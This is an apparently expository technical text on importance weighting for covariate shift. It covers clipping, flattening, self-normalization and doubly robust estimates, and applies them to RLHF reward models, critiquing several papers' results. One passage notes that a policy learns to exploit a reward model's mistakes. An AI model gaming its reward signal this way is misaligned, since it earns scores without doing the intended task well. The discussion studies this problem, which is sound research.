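The second moment can be small even when the ratio is unbounded. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the example of N(0,1) and N(0.05,1), where the second moment is 1.0025.

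The guarantee is loose. In the running example with d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.91 for 1,000 labels, so the guarantee barely constrains a loss that can't exceed 1. The term falls to 0.19 with 100,000 labels. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the term takes 6.3 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual square-root rate.

The error does depend on the second moment, however. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for bounded weights. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, then with at least a small fixed probability, the weighted loss of some model is off by at least √((E_q[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

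For two normal distributions, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the standard deviation of the labeled states is more than 0.71 times that of the visited states. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this threshold on a two-dimensional classification task with exact weights. Weighted training succeeded when the labeled clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 labels. Robot demonstrations could easily fall below the threshold, since an expert moves more consistently than a policy that is still learning.

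A weighted classifier can converge without a finite second moment, though sometimes very slowly. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) proves bounds that need only a finite moment of some order above 1, and it supplies full proofs where earlier ones were wrong or incomplete. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) is therefore too strict when it says that convergence requires a finite second moment.

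### What clipping removes

Clipping at a ceiling c replaces w(s) with min(w(s), c). Subtracting the clipped loss from the true one gives the bias:

E_p[L(s)] − E_q[min(w(s), c) · L(s)] = E_q[max(w(s) − c, 0) · L(s)].

If the loss is never negative, the right-hand side isn't either, so clipping underestimates the reward model's loss on average. The whole shortfall comes from states that the policy visits more than c times as often as they appear in the labeled data. In the drawer example, clipping the weights at 5 lowers the estimated error rate from 26% to 12%.

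In the running example, the weight exp(x − 1/2) reaches 5 at x = 2.11. About 1.7% of labeled states and 13% of visited states lie beyond that point. Two sums show what the ceiling does:

- The average weight falls from 1 to 0.866 + 5 × 0.0175, or about 0.95. The first number is the share of visited states below the ceiling.
- The second moment falls from 2.72 to 1.48 + 25 × 0.0175, or about 1.91.

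The effective sample size rises from 37% to about 48% of the number of labels.

Clipping lowers the average weight by only 5%, but it can bias an estimated loss much more. If the expert's reward is −x² and the reward model always predicts −1, the model's mean squared error on visited states is 7, but the estimate from the clipped weights is only 4.0. Clipping removes weight far to the right, where the model's errors are largest.

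Clipping harms training less than evaluation. A straight line fitted with the clipped weights has a slope of −1.64, compared with −2 for exact weights, and its error on visited states is 2.16 instead of 2. A developer may therefore want to clip weights for training and use unclipped ones for evaluation.

### Where to put the ceiling

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, recommends a ceiling that grows with the square root of the number of labels. Because min(w, c)² is at most c · w, the variance of the clipped estimate is at most

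c · E_p[ℓ²] / n,

even if the second moment of w is infinite. The variance vanishes if c grows more slowly than n, and the bias vanishes as long as c keeps growing. A ceiling of √n meets both conditions.

The best ceiling depends on how common large weights are. Ionides assumes that the density of the weight among labeled states falls like z^−(a + 2) for large weights z. The bias then shrinks like c^−a as the ceiling c rises. If a is below 1, the second moment is infinite and the best ceiling grows like n^(1/(1 + a)), which is faster than √n. Less clipping is therefore better when the tail is heavier, because more of the true average comes from large weights. If a is above 1, clipping can't improve on the usual rate of 1/n, but a ceiling of √n keeps that rate and somewhat reduces the error.

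The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated error rate in the drawer example when there are few labels. The true error rate is 0.257.

| Labels | Error without clipping | Ceiling √n | Error with ceiling √n | Best ceiling | Error with best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 5.5 | 0.19 | 4.6 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.15 | 8.1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 32 | 0.053 | 11.4 | 0.052 |

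With 1,000 labels, the largest weight is 12, so the rule no longer clips anything. Clipping could barely reduce the error at that sample size, and a fixed ceiling of 5 would raise it to 0.14, nearly three times the error without clipping.

The square-root rule assumes that the exact weights average one. If the weights have the wrong scale, the developer should multiply the ceiling by their average. The rule also can't always raise a very low effective sample size. In the 100-feature example with 1,000 labels, fewer than one label on average has a weight above the ceiling of about 32, so the effective sample size stays at about 3.

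The labels themselves can also determine the ceiling. For each candidate c, Ionides estimates the bias as

b̂(c) = −(1/n) · Σ_i max(w_i − c, 0) · ℓ_i,

squares it, subtracts the sampling variance of b̂(c), and adds the estimated variance of the clipped average. The chosen ceiling minimizes the total. In simulations with two normal distributions, this procedure and the square-root rule both came close to the best possible ceiling. A ceiling that grew like n^(1/4) did badly in large samples because its bias shrank too slowly. But b̂(c) uses the unclipped weights, so it is reliable only if the ratio is.

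*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) also adapts the threshold to the sample and offers guarantees for a finite number of labels. It limits each term of the average, which for a reward model would be the weight times the loss. Ionides considers that option but prefers to clip only the weights, because extreme values of the quantity being averaged contribute a large part of the result. For a reward model, those extreme values are the largest losses, which are the serious mistakes that an evaluation should find.

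In Cortes and colleagues' classification experiment, clipping made no difference until it capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then accuracy got worse. Their weights were exact, and they expect clipping to help more when large weights come from errors in the estimated ratio than when they are correct. A developer working with camera frames usually has both correct and erroneous large weights and can't tell them apart.

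They also propose evening out the weights by sorting the labels by weight, dividing them into equal-sized groups, and giving every label its group's average weight. This keeps the total weight unchanged. Using a single group is the same as not weighting, and putting each label in its own group keeps the exact weights. They choose the number of groups by cross-validation. In the same experiment, the trained model improved faster with the averaged weights than with the exact weights as labels were added.

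### Flattening and relative ratios

Flattening replaces w(s) with w(s)^λ, which is also what an L2 penalty on the classifier does in the running example. Here the developer chooses λ directly, from 0 for no correction to 1 for the full ratio. Shimodaira showed that the best weights for moderate sample sizes lie between these extremes. The flattened weights are correct for a policy that visits the distribution

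p_λ(s) ∝ p(s)^λ · q(s)^(1 − λ).

In the running example, weighting the expert-labeled states by w^λ gives the distribution N(λ,1), so λ = 0.5 corrects for half the policy's shift. The effective sample size is e^(−λ²) times the number of labels. Flattening does not bound an unbounded w, but if w never exceeds M, the flattened weight never exceeds M^λ.

In the 100-feature example, the fraction is e^(−25λ²), so λ must be 0.2 to raise the effective sample size to 37% of the number of labels. The weights then correct for one fifth of the shift in each feature. Even λ = 0.5 leaves an effective sample size of only about 2 for every 1,000 labels in large samples.

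The relative density ratio, which Makoto Yamada and co-authors introduced in 2011, is

w_α(s) = p(s) / (α · p(s) + (1 − α) · q(s)) = w(s) / (α · w(s) + 1 − α).

The relative ratio can't exceed 1/α. Xu and colleagues, who applied it to the celebrity photographs, point out that its denominator is positive wherever p is, so the ratio exists even where overlap fails. The expert labels are still missing there, though.

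What the relative ratio corrects for depends on where the labels come from. On labels from q, it targets a distribution proportional to

1 / (α/q(s) + (1 − α)/p(s)),

a weighted harmonic mean of p and q. This is a compromise, like flattening. But if a share α of the labels comes from visited frames, the relative ratio is the exact weight and there is no bias. The average squared weight is then at most 1/α, so in large samples the effective sample size is at least a share α of the labels, however far apart p and q are. If the expert labeled 200 visited frames and 800 demonstration frames in the 100-feature example, the 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of at least about 200, compared with 3 for demonstrations alone.

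The next table compares the methods in the running example, with all labels from q. The last two columns give large-sample results after dividing the weights by their average. The constant model's true error is 7.

| Weights | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Estimated error of the constant model, −1 | True error of a line fitted with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 2 | 7 |
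| Exact ratio | Unbounded | 37% | 7 | 2 |
| Clipped, c = 5 | 5 | 48% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.8 | Unbounded | 53% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | Unbounded | 78% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Relative, α = 0.2 | 5 | 62% | 3.3 | 2.4 |

All the partial corrections produce a much better line than no weights, but they seriously underestimate the constant model's error. Flattening with λ = 0.8 does slightly better here than clipping at 5, but which method does better depends on the shape of the ratio. Clipping leaves small and medium weights unchanged, which is an advantage if only a few large weights are wrong.

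### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalization replaces the weighted average with

R̃ = Σ_i w_i · ℓ_i / Σ_i w_i.

Self-normalizing the weights cancels any constant factor they are all wrong by. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *iterative importance sampling* (2017), notes that this is why the method works when p and q are known only up to unknown constants. With classifier-based weights, forgetting to correct for sample sizes therefore no longer distorts the estimated error.

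The price is a small bias, because the average of a quotient is not the quotient of the averages. Let A be the average of w_i · ℓ_i and B the average of w_i, so that R̃ = A/B. Over repeated samples A averages R and B averages 1. The error is

R̃ − R = (A − R · B) / B ≈ (A − R · B) · (2 − B),

since 1/B is close to 2 − B when B is close to 1. The quantity A − R · B is the average of w_i · (ℓ_i − R), which has mean zero. Only its covariance with B remains, and taking expectations gives

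bias ≈ −E_q[w² · (ℓ − R)] / n,

variance ≈ E_q[w² · (ℓ − R)²] / n.

The squared bias shrinks like 1/n², so the variance soon dominates. In the drawer example, the bias is about −0.97/n, or −0.001 with 1,000 labels. The variance is 1.90/n, a third less than the 2.83/n of the ordinary weighted average, because a sample with too many wrong-drawer frames raises both A and B, and the division partly cancels this error. The advantage disappears when the frames with large weights have losses far below the average. For example, if the reward model never misjudged a wrong-drawer frame, self-normalization would slightly increase the variance.

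Normalized weights can't exceed one, but Cortes and colleagues point out that a single label can still outweigh all the others combined when the labeled and visited distributions are far apart.

Normalization can also hide missing labels. If the expert never labeled a wrong-drawer frame, the remaining weights average 0.4, which clearly indicates that labels are missing for 60% of visited frames. Dividing by 0.4 brings the average to 1, so the gap no longer shows, and raises the estimated error rate from 1.7% to 4.3%, still far below the true 26%. A developer should record the average weight before dividing by it.

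### Full-set and minibatch normalization

When training uses the full set of labels, the sum of the weights is a constant, so dividing by it doesn't change which model has the lowest weighted loss. It does change the balance between the loss and any penalty on the parameters and, with plain gradient descent, the effective step size. Self-normalizing therefore lets a developer keep the same penalty and learning rate when the weights change.

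Normalization has a larger effect when the weights depend on the model being trained. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims studied this case in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), where a decision rule is learned from logged choices and their outcomes. Each logged choice is weighted by the new rule's probability of making it, divided by the old rule's. If all losses are positive, training can reduce the unnormalized loss by giving the logged choices low probability, which makes all the weights small. They call this propensity overfitting. Dividing by the sum of the weights counteracts it. Training a reward model can't reduce its loss this way, because the density ratios stay fixed during training.

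Neural networks usually train on minibatches, small random subsets of the labels. If the code normalizes the weights within each minibatch, the divisor changes from batch to batch, and it is largest in batches that contain a highly weighted label. Such labels then lose influence. With independent draws and batches of size b, a label of weight w has an average influence of

w · E[b / (w + W)],

where W is the total weight of the other b − 1 labels in its batch. At b = 1 the influence is 1 for every label, so the weighting disappears completely. It can never exceed b.

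For wrong-drawer frames, which should have a weight of 12, the average influence is as follows:

| Batch size | Influence of a wrong-drawer frame |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 9.9 |
| Full set | 12 |

Normalizing the weights within each batch therefore works like clipping with an unintended ceiling set by the batch size. A developer who halves the batch size to save memory also weakens the correction. To avoid this, the developer can compute one divisor from the full set and use it in every batch. Alternatively, the developer can draw labels into batches with probability proportional to their weights and leave the loss unweighted. This gives the right objective on average and avoids occasional very large training steps, although it doesn't increase the effective sample size.

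### Choosing the strength of the correction

A developer can't use ordinary cross-validation to choose c, λ or α, because it measures the loss on labeled states and so favors little or no weighting. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) multiplies each held-out loss by the density ratio w. If the developer holds out one label at a time and trains on the other n − 1, the held-out state is independent of the trained model, so the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on visited states of a model trained on n − 1 labels. This holds for any loss function and training method, provided the ratio is exact and the labeling rule doesn't change.

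In one of their tests, they fit straight lines to a curved function using 150 labels. Labeled inputs were centered at 1 and test inputs at 2. They tried 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The line chosen by weighted validation had an average test error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 from picking the best line in each repetition. The line chosen by ordinary validation averaged 0.356. Estimating the densities from data made the results only slightly worse, but the problem had a single input and simple distributions.

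Validation should use the full ratio as weights, even if training does not. If a developer scores models with weights flattened to λ = 0.5, then with enough labels the model trained with those same weights will score best, even if another model performs better on the states the policy visits.

Weighted validation is noisy for the same reason as weighted training. In the drawer example, estimating the error rate of 0.257 from 200 held-out labels gives a standard error of about 0.10, so it's hard to tell a good setting from a mediocre one. Kouw and Loog point out that cross-validation already has variance, and the variance of the weights adds directly to it. In the hardest case of their experiment on choosing an L2 penalty, smoothed nearest-neighbor counts did best among the estimated weights, but they led to an average penalty of 64, while the best choice was 296. A developer can reduce the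 noise by comparing only a few settings and by averaging the difference between two models' losses on the same labels, which often varies less than either loss.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid choosing a single λ by averaging linear models fitted with several values. They use the labels and the unlabeled target inputs to decide how much each fit counts. If the model is misspecified, the result is asymptotically as good as the best possible weighted average of the fits. If the model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample size shifts the average toward the unweighted fit, which is then the most precise.

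Zhang and colleagues also derive the sampling variance of a fit with a fixed λ. One part comes from noise in the labels and the other from the misfit of the model, and both involve the weights raised to the power 2λ. In their simulations and one application to real data, averaging often predicted better than choosing a single λ. Their theory covers linear models with a fixed number of features, so it would apply to a linear reward model on a few features of each frame, but not to a network trained on whole images.

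### Smoothing the largest weights

Clipping gives all weights above the ceiling the same value. Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The method then replaces those weights with typical values from the fitted curve, in the same order. One freakishly large weight thus shrinks toward what the other large weights suggest. In the fitted distribution, the probability that a weight exceeds the start of the tail by more than t is

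(1 + k · t/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail.

The estimate of k is also a diagnostic. A distribution with this tail has a finite second moment only if k is below 1/2, and a finite mean only if k is below 1. A rough calculation for 1,000 labels gives k of about 0.3 in the running example and about 2 in the 100-feature example. A k of 2 would normally mean an infinite average weight. The true average is 1, but in a sample of only 1,000 labels the weights behave as if it were infinite. The estimate of k is therefore more useful here than knowing that the second moment is finite in both examples.

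Like the effective sample size, k depends only on the weights of the available labels, so it can look acceptable even when those labels happen to miss a failure that the policy often repeats. Smoothing also treats large weights as due to chance, so it may reduce correct ones.

### Adding a prediction of the loss

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a second model, g(s), that predicts the reward model's loss at each state. The developer averages this prediction over m visited states z_1, …, z_m, which need no labels, then uses the weighted labels to correct it:

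R̂_DR = (1/m) · Σ_j g(z_j) + (1/n) · Σ_i v(s_i) · (ℓ_i − g(s_i)).

For fixed v and g, the true loss minus the average of this estimate is

E_q[(w(s) − v(s)) · (L(s) − g(s))].

The bias is zero if either the weights or the predicted losses are exact. If both are roughly right, it depends on the product of their errors. In the drawer example, suppose g predicts an error rate of 0.30 for wrong-drawer frames, where the true rate is 0.40, and is correct for the other frames. With the weights clipped at 5, the bias falls from 0.14 to 0.035. But g is trained on the same labels, so it has to extrapolate where labeled frames are rare.

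Sashank Reddi, Barnabás Póczos and Alexander Smola apply a related idea to training in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction* (2015). They first fit a model without weights, which is biased but stable. They then fit a weighted model and penalize it for moving away from the first one, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would pull the parameters toward zero. The result stays close to the unweighted fit when there are few effective labels and approaches the weighted fit as their number grows.

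### Weights in the wrong order

None of these methods corrects weights that rank the labels in the wrong order. Flattening and the relative ratio never reverse the order of two weights, and Pareto smoothing keeps it. Clipping can make two weights equal but can't reverse their order, and self-normalization keeps their proportions. If the classifier gives a success in dim light five times the weight of a wrong-drawer failure in bright light, flattening with λ = 0.5 reduces the factor to about 2.2, but the success still counts for more.

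The classifier that uses only the lighting is a more extreme case, because its weights still depend only on the lighting after clipping, flattening or mixing. If the reward model's errors don't depend on the lighting, the self-normalized error rate stays at 5% for every ceiling, exponent and mixture, while the true rate is 26%. Settings that make the weights more even raise the effective sample size, which makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

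The doubly robust estimate can partly compensate because it also uses predicted losses. With the lighting-only weights and the predicted loss of 0.30 for wrong-drawer frames, it gives an error rate of about 20%. The weights contribute only half a percentage point of that, and the predicted losses contribute the rest.

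## Reweighting preference labels toward a language model's current responses

With language models, a developer who knows which model wrote the labeled responses can calculate the density ratio exactly instead of estimating it. The resulting weights are still very uneven, which is a problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains reward models with such weights and reports clear improvements over standard training. But it flattens the weights so strongly that other parts of the method probably account for most of the improvement.

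Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pretrained model first learns to imitate good example responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the original one. Here a state is a prompt x together with a response a. The labeled distribution q is over the original model's responses, and the visited distribution p is over the current policy's responses.

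The reward model f usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the person chose a, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(f(x, a) − f(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

### The weight of a pair

Each label covers two responses, which the original model wrote independently. The density ratio for a labeled pair is therefore the probability of the prompt, both responses and the person's choice under the current policy, divided by the same probability under the original model. The prompts come from the same source in both cases, and the person's choice depends only on the text, so these factors cancel:

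w(x, a, b) = (p(a|x) / q(a|x)) · (p(b|x) / q(b|x)).

Canceling the person's choice relies on the covariate shift assumption, which is more plausible here than for camera frames. The annotator and the reward model read the same text, so hidden information, such as a block behind the gripper, can't change the labeling rule. Overlap also holds unless the developer samples with a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens, because a language model otherwise gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability.

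But the weights can be extreme even when every response has positive probability. Each response's ratio is a product over its tokens, and a pair's KL divergence is twice that of a single response. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, estimating with exact weights takes roughly e^KL labeled pairs. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496, or about e^12.5, which is enough only while the policy stays within about 6 nats of the original model per response, or 0.06 nats per token for a 106-token response. Their plots include policies that diverge by tens of nats. At 20 nats per response, exact weights would require more than 10^17 pairs.

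### Inconsistency and error bounds

The case for weighting starts from what happens with unlimited labels. Let θ_q be the reward model's best parameters on pairs from the original model, θ_p its best parameters on pairs from the current policy, and L_p the expected loss on the policy's pairs. Ordinary training converges to θ_q. By the definition of θ_p,

L_p(θ_q) ≥ L_p(θ_p).

The two sides are equal before the first policy update, when p and q are the same. After that, a misspecified reward model generally scores the policy's responses less accurately than it could, and more labels from the original model don't fix this. Ackermann and colleagues therefore call ordinary training inconsistent. Because the policy learns from these scores, it may not reach the best behavior even with unlimited labels and training time.

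Minimizing the weighted loss leads to θ_p instead. If no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters θ̃ fitted to N weighted pairs satisfy

L_p(θ̃) − L_p(θ_p) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / N),

where R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class of reward models can fit random labels. Both terms are proportional to the largest weight. With 278,496 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 0.005 · W · C, so the bound says nothing once W exceeds about 194. Two 106-token responses reach that weight if the policy makes each of their tokens just 2.5% more likely.

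Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much worse the unweighted model can be, and point out that this bound stays positive even with unlimited labels. They take this to show that weighting helps, but the actual difference could be zero even when its upper bound is positive.

A newer theory asks how far an ordinary, unweighted reward model can mislead a policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write e for the reward model's error on a single response, its score minus the true reward. Moving the average from p to q and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

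|E_p[e]| = |E_q[w · e]| ≤ √E_q[w²] · √E_q[e²].

The error in the policy's average reward is thus at most the typical error on labeled responses times the square root of the weights' second moment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error is 0.1, the bound is uninformative when the second moment exceeds 100, which corresponds to an effective sample size below 1% of the labeled sample. At a divergence of 20 nats per response, the square root of the second moment is at least e^10, or about 22,000.

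This is a worst case that occurs only when the error is proportional to the density ratio, although a policy that shifts toward overrated responses does move closer to it. Tang and colleagues also split the multiplier into one factor for a change in prompts and another for a change in responses, since the two have different remedies. For a change in responses, they recommend collecting preference labels on responses closer to the policy's own. The squared error in their bound is hard to measure in practice because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

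### The retraining loop

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would follow the theory most closely but would be too expensive. Off-policy corrected reward modeling does it in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the original model, have them labeled, and train a reward model without weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute the weight of every labeled pair under the new policy, and train a new reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
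4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the reward the policy can expect.
5. Train the policy on another 100,000 responses, then return to step 3 if another round is to follow.

Two rounds therefore involve one weighted reward model, and three rounds involve two. The method needs no new labels. On eight GPUs, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training with the same number of sampled responses.

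Retraining more often made the results worse. The group suspects the value network, which is inaccurate for some time after each reset.

### Results with a simulated judge

Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, labeled the preferences in place of human annotators. It always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels had none of the noise of human judgments. The same model evaluated the final policies by win rate, the share of prompts for which it scored the policy's response higher than a reference response from the dataset.

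The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The policies were open language models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Standard training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest Pythia model, which was trained with GRPO, a related algorithm.

| Task and model | Original model | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
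|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for three rounds. The difference of 10.7 points is too large to be chance. The other rows come from single runs, and chance could explain the small gains on the chat task. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of Skywork-Reward as both labeler and judge, Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds.

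The complete method therefore works better than standard PPO in these tests. But it differs from standard PPO in several ways besides the weights.

### How much the weights contributed

To reduce the variance, Ackermann and colleagues use a relative density ratio and raise it to the power 0.001, which flattens it. A ratio of e^100 becomes e^0.1, or 1.105. Ratios that large almost never occur in the labeled data, because exact weights average one over labeled pairs, so at most one pair in e^20 can have a ratio above e^20. The exponent turns a ratio of e^20 into 1.02.

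The relative ratio limits the weights further. Its denominator mixes 90% of the labeled distribution with 10% of the visited one, so the ratio can't exceed 10. After it is raised to the power 0.001, the largest weight any pair could have in the main language-model experiments is 1.0023. A pair that the policy has made e^100 times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. If the log ratios of the labeled pairs had a standard deviation of 50 nats, the flattened weights would have an effective sample size of more than 99% of the number of labels. Flattening the weights removes the variance problem, but it also removes almost all of the correction. In the running example, an exponent of 0.001 would correct for only a thousandth of the policy's shift.

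Ackermann and colleagues suggest a more intuitive reading of the exponent. Responses in their chat experiments have 106 tokens, so they say 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. The weight covers two responses, so the mean over all 212 tokens requires about 0.005. An exponent of 0.001 would be right for pairs with 1,000 tokens in total.

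They also tried larger exponents over two rounds on the summarization task with a variant of Pythia 1B. The table gives the results without the mixture in the denominator, along with the weights each exponent produces.

| Exponent | Weight if the ratio is e^10 | Weight if the ratio is e^(−100) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
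| 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 72.2% |

Standard PPO reached a win rate of 64.4% in this comparison. Every exponent did better, but the win rate does not rise or fall steadily with the strength of the correction. An exponent that makes the weights almost equal gives the same win rate as one ten times larger, and the win rate is about four points lower in between. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the exponent has a noticeable effect. Random variation explains these differences at least as well, since the win rate after two rounds had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds in the main experiment.

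A second set of experiments, with one seed each, separates some of the other changes:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| Changing the reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between standard PPO and three rounds. This change lets the policy move further from the original model, because each round measures the distance from a new starting point. Weakening the KL penalty in standard PPO also helped, but not as much as the full method.

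The remaining 4.2 points can't all be attributed to the weights either, because the full method also trains new reward models. By the end of the first round, the policy has learned to exploit the first reward model's mistakes. A second model trained on the same pairs with the same loss would probably make somewhat different mistakes, so the policy would lose some of the reward it gained by exploiting the first. Ackermann and colleagues cite studies in which training against several reward models at once improved the policy.

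Retraining the reward model without weights would distinguish between these explanations. This requires no new method, since an exponent of zero gives every pair a weight of one. Ackermann and colleagues do not report this test. Their ablations without weights keep the first reward model throughout, and the smallest exponent they tried was 0.001. Because 0.001 is so close to zero, the good results at that setting suggest that an unweighted retrained reward model would have done about as well. Confirming this would require runs with several seeds, the same resets and the same change of KL reference.

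### Weighting by the current probability alone

The method of Ackermann and colleagues needs the probability that the original model gave each labeled response. Many preference datasets contain responses from several models, and the probabilities aren't available for some of them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by leaving out the original model's probability, q. Its method, weighted preference optimization, weights each pair by p(a|x) · p(b|x), the probability that the current policy would write both responses.

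They apply these weights to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To justify the weights, they imagine sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping only those in the dataset. Each pair's frequency is then proportional to its probability under the policy.

This reasoning leaves out how often similar pairs already appear in the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues show that the correction is exact only if the labeled responses come from a uniform distribution. Otherwise, weighting samples from q by p targets a distribution proportional to p · q, which favors responses that are likely under both models. In the running example, where labeled states follow N(0,1) and visited states follow N(1,1), the weighted states would follow N(0.5,0.5), so the mean would move only halfway and the distribution would become narrower.

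The raw probabilities of whole responses vary too much to serve as weights. Zhou and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, after dividing each one by the average probability of tokens sampled from the policy at that position. If the policy considers ten tokens equally likely, for example, each token's probability and the average are both 0.1, so the adjusted value is 1. Without this adjustment, prompts with many good answers would get low weights only because the policy is less certain about them.

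The experiments compare weighted and unweighted training on responses from other models, with five seeds for each method. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, adjusted for response length.

| Policy | DPO | DPO with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 33.8% |

This is better evidence that weights matter than the results for off-policy corrected reward modeling, although it concerns training a policy rather than a reward model. The gain may not come from correcting a distribution shift, however. Weighting only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as the full weight, while weighting only by the probability of the preferred response was usually worse than using no weights. A correction for covariate shift would need both factors. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses,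 which may be more useful when the policy is likely to write them.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared the two methods and got mixed results, although they describe the improvement from weighting as consistent. The weighted version was ahead on summaries with Pythia 1B (47.0% to 43.7%) and slightly ahead with Pythia 6.9B and Qwen. It was behind with Pythia 2.8B and on both chat tests, by up to 3.1 points.

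Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting does not fully replace preference data from the current policy. They got their best results by combining the policy's own responses with responses from a stronger model.

### Synthetic labels and reward models that track the policy

Another way to update a reward model is to train it on the policy's current responses with automatically generated preference labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, sample ten responses to each prompt and group those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, they take the preferred response from that group and the rejected one from the rest. They add these synthetic pairs to the human-labeled ones, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again from the original model.

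This solves the problem of missing overlap, because the training data now include responses from the visited distribution. But it replaces the human labeling rule with one that favors the most common answer. The synthetic labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferred responses were also longer on average (510 characters versus 449), so the reward model may learn to favor length.

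Even so, the method raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model over PPO, from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated annotators and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. Retraining alone doesn't explain these gains, because when Lang and colleagues used labels that were only 52% accurate, the win rate was 46.0%, slightly below PPO.

Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the method, so they implemented it themselves, and their version did worse. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. It beat PPO in only one of four settings, the chat task with Pythia 1B.

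In the more recent *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numerical representations from which the policy predicts the next token. After each policy update, they train only the parts of the reward model that combine these representations and produce the score. This takes little enough compute to do at every training step.

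Each training pair consists of the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest for a prompt. Another loss term pushes the scores within a group further apart. Huang and colleagues report win rates 5.2% to 8.0% higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.3% higher on summaries than with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and an ordinary reward model. However, the pairs contain no new information about what people prefer. If the reward model overrates a response that the policy has learned to write, it may label that response as preferred, and training on that label may reinforce the error.

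### Evidence from robotics and control

Ackermann and colleagues ran only one test outside language. The policy chooses a point in a square, and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model has a single hidden layer of four units, far too few to fit the whole surface. Both distributions are known, so the group can compute the ratio exactly, and they use it as the weight without flattening it.

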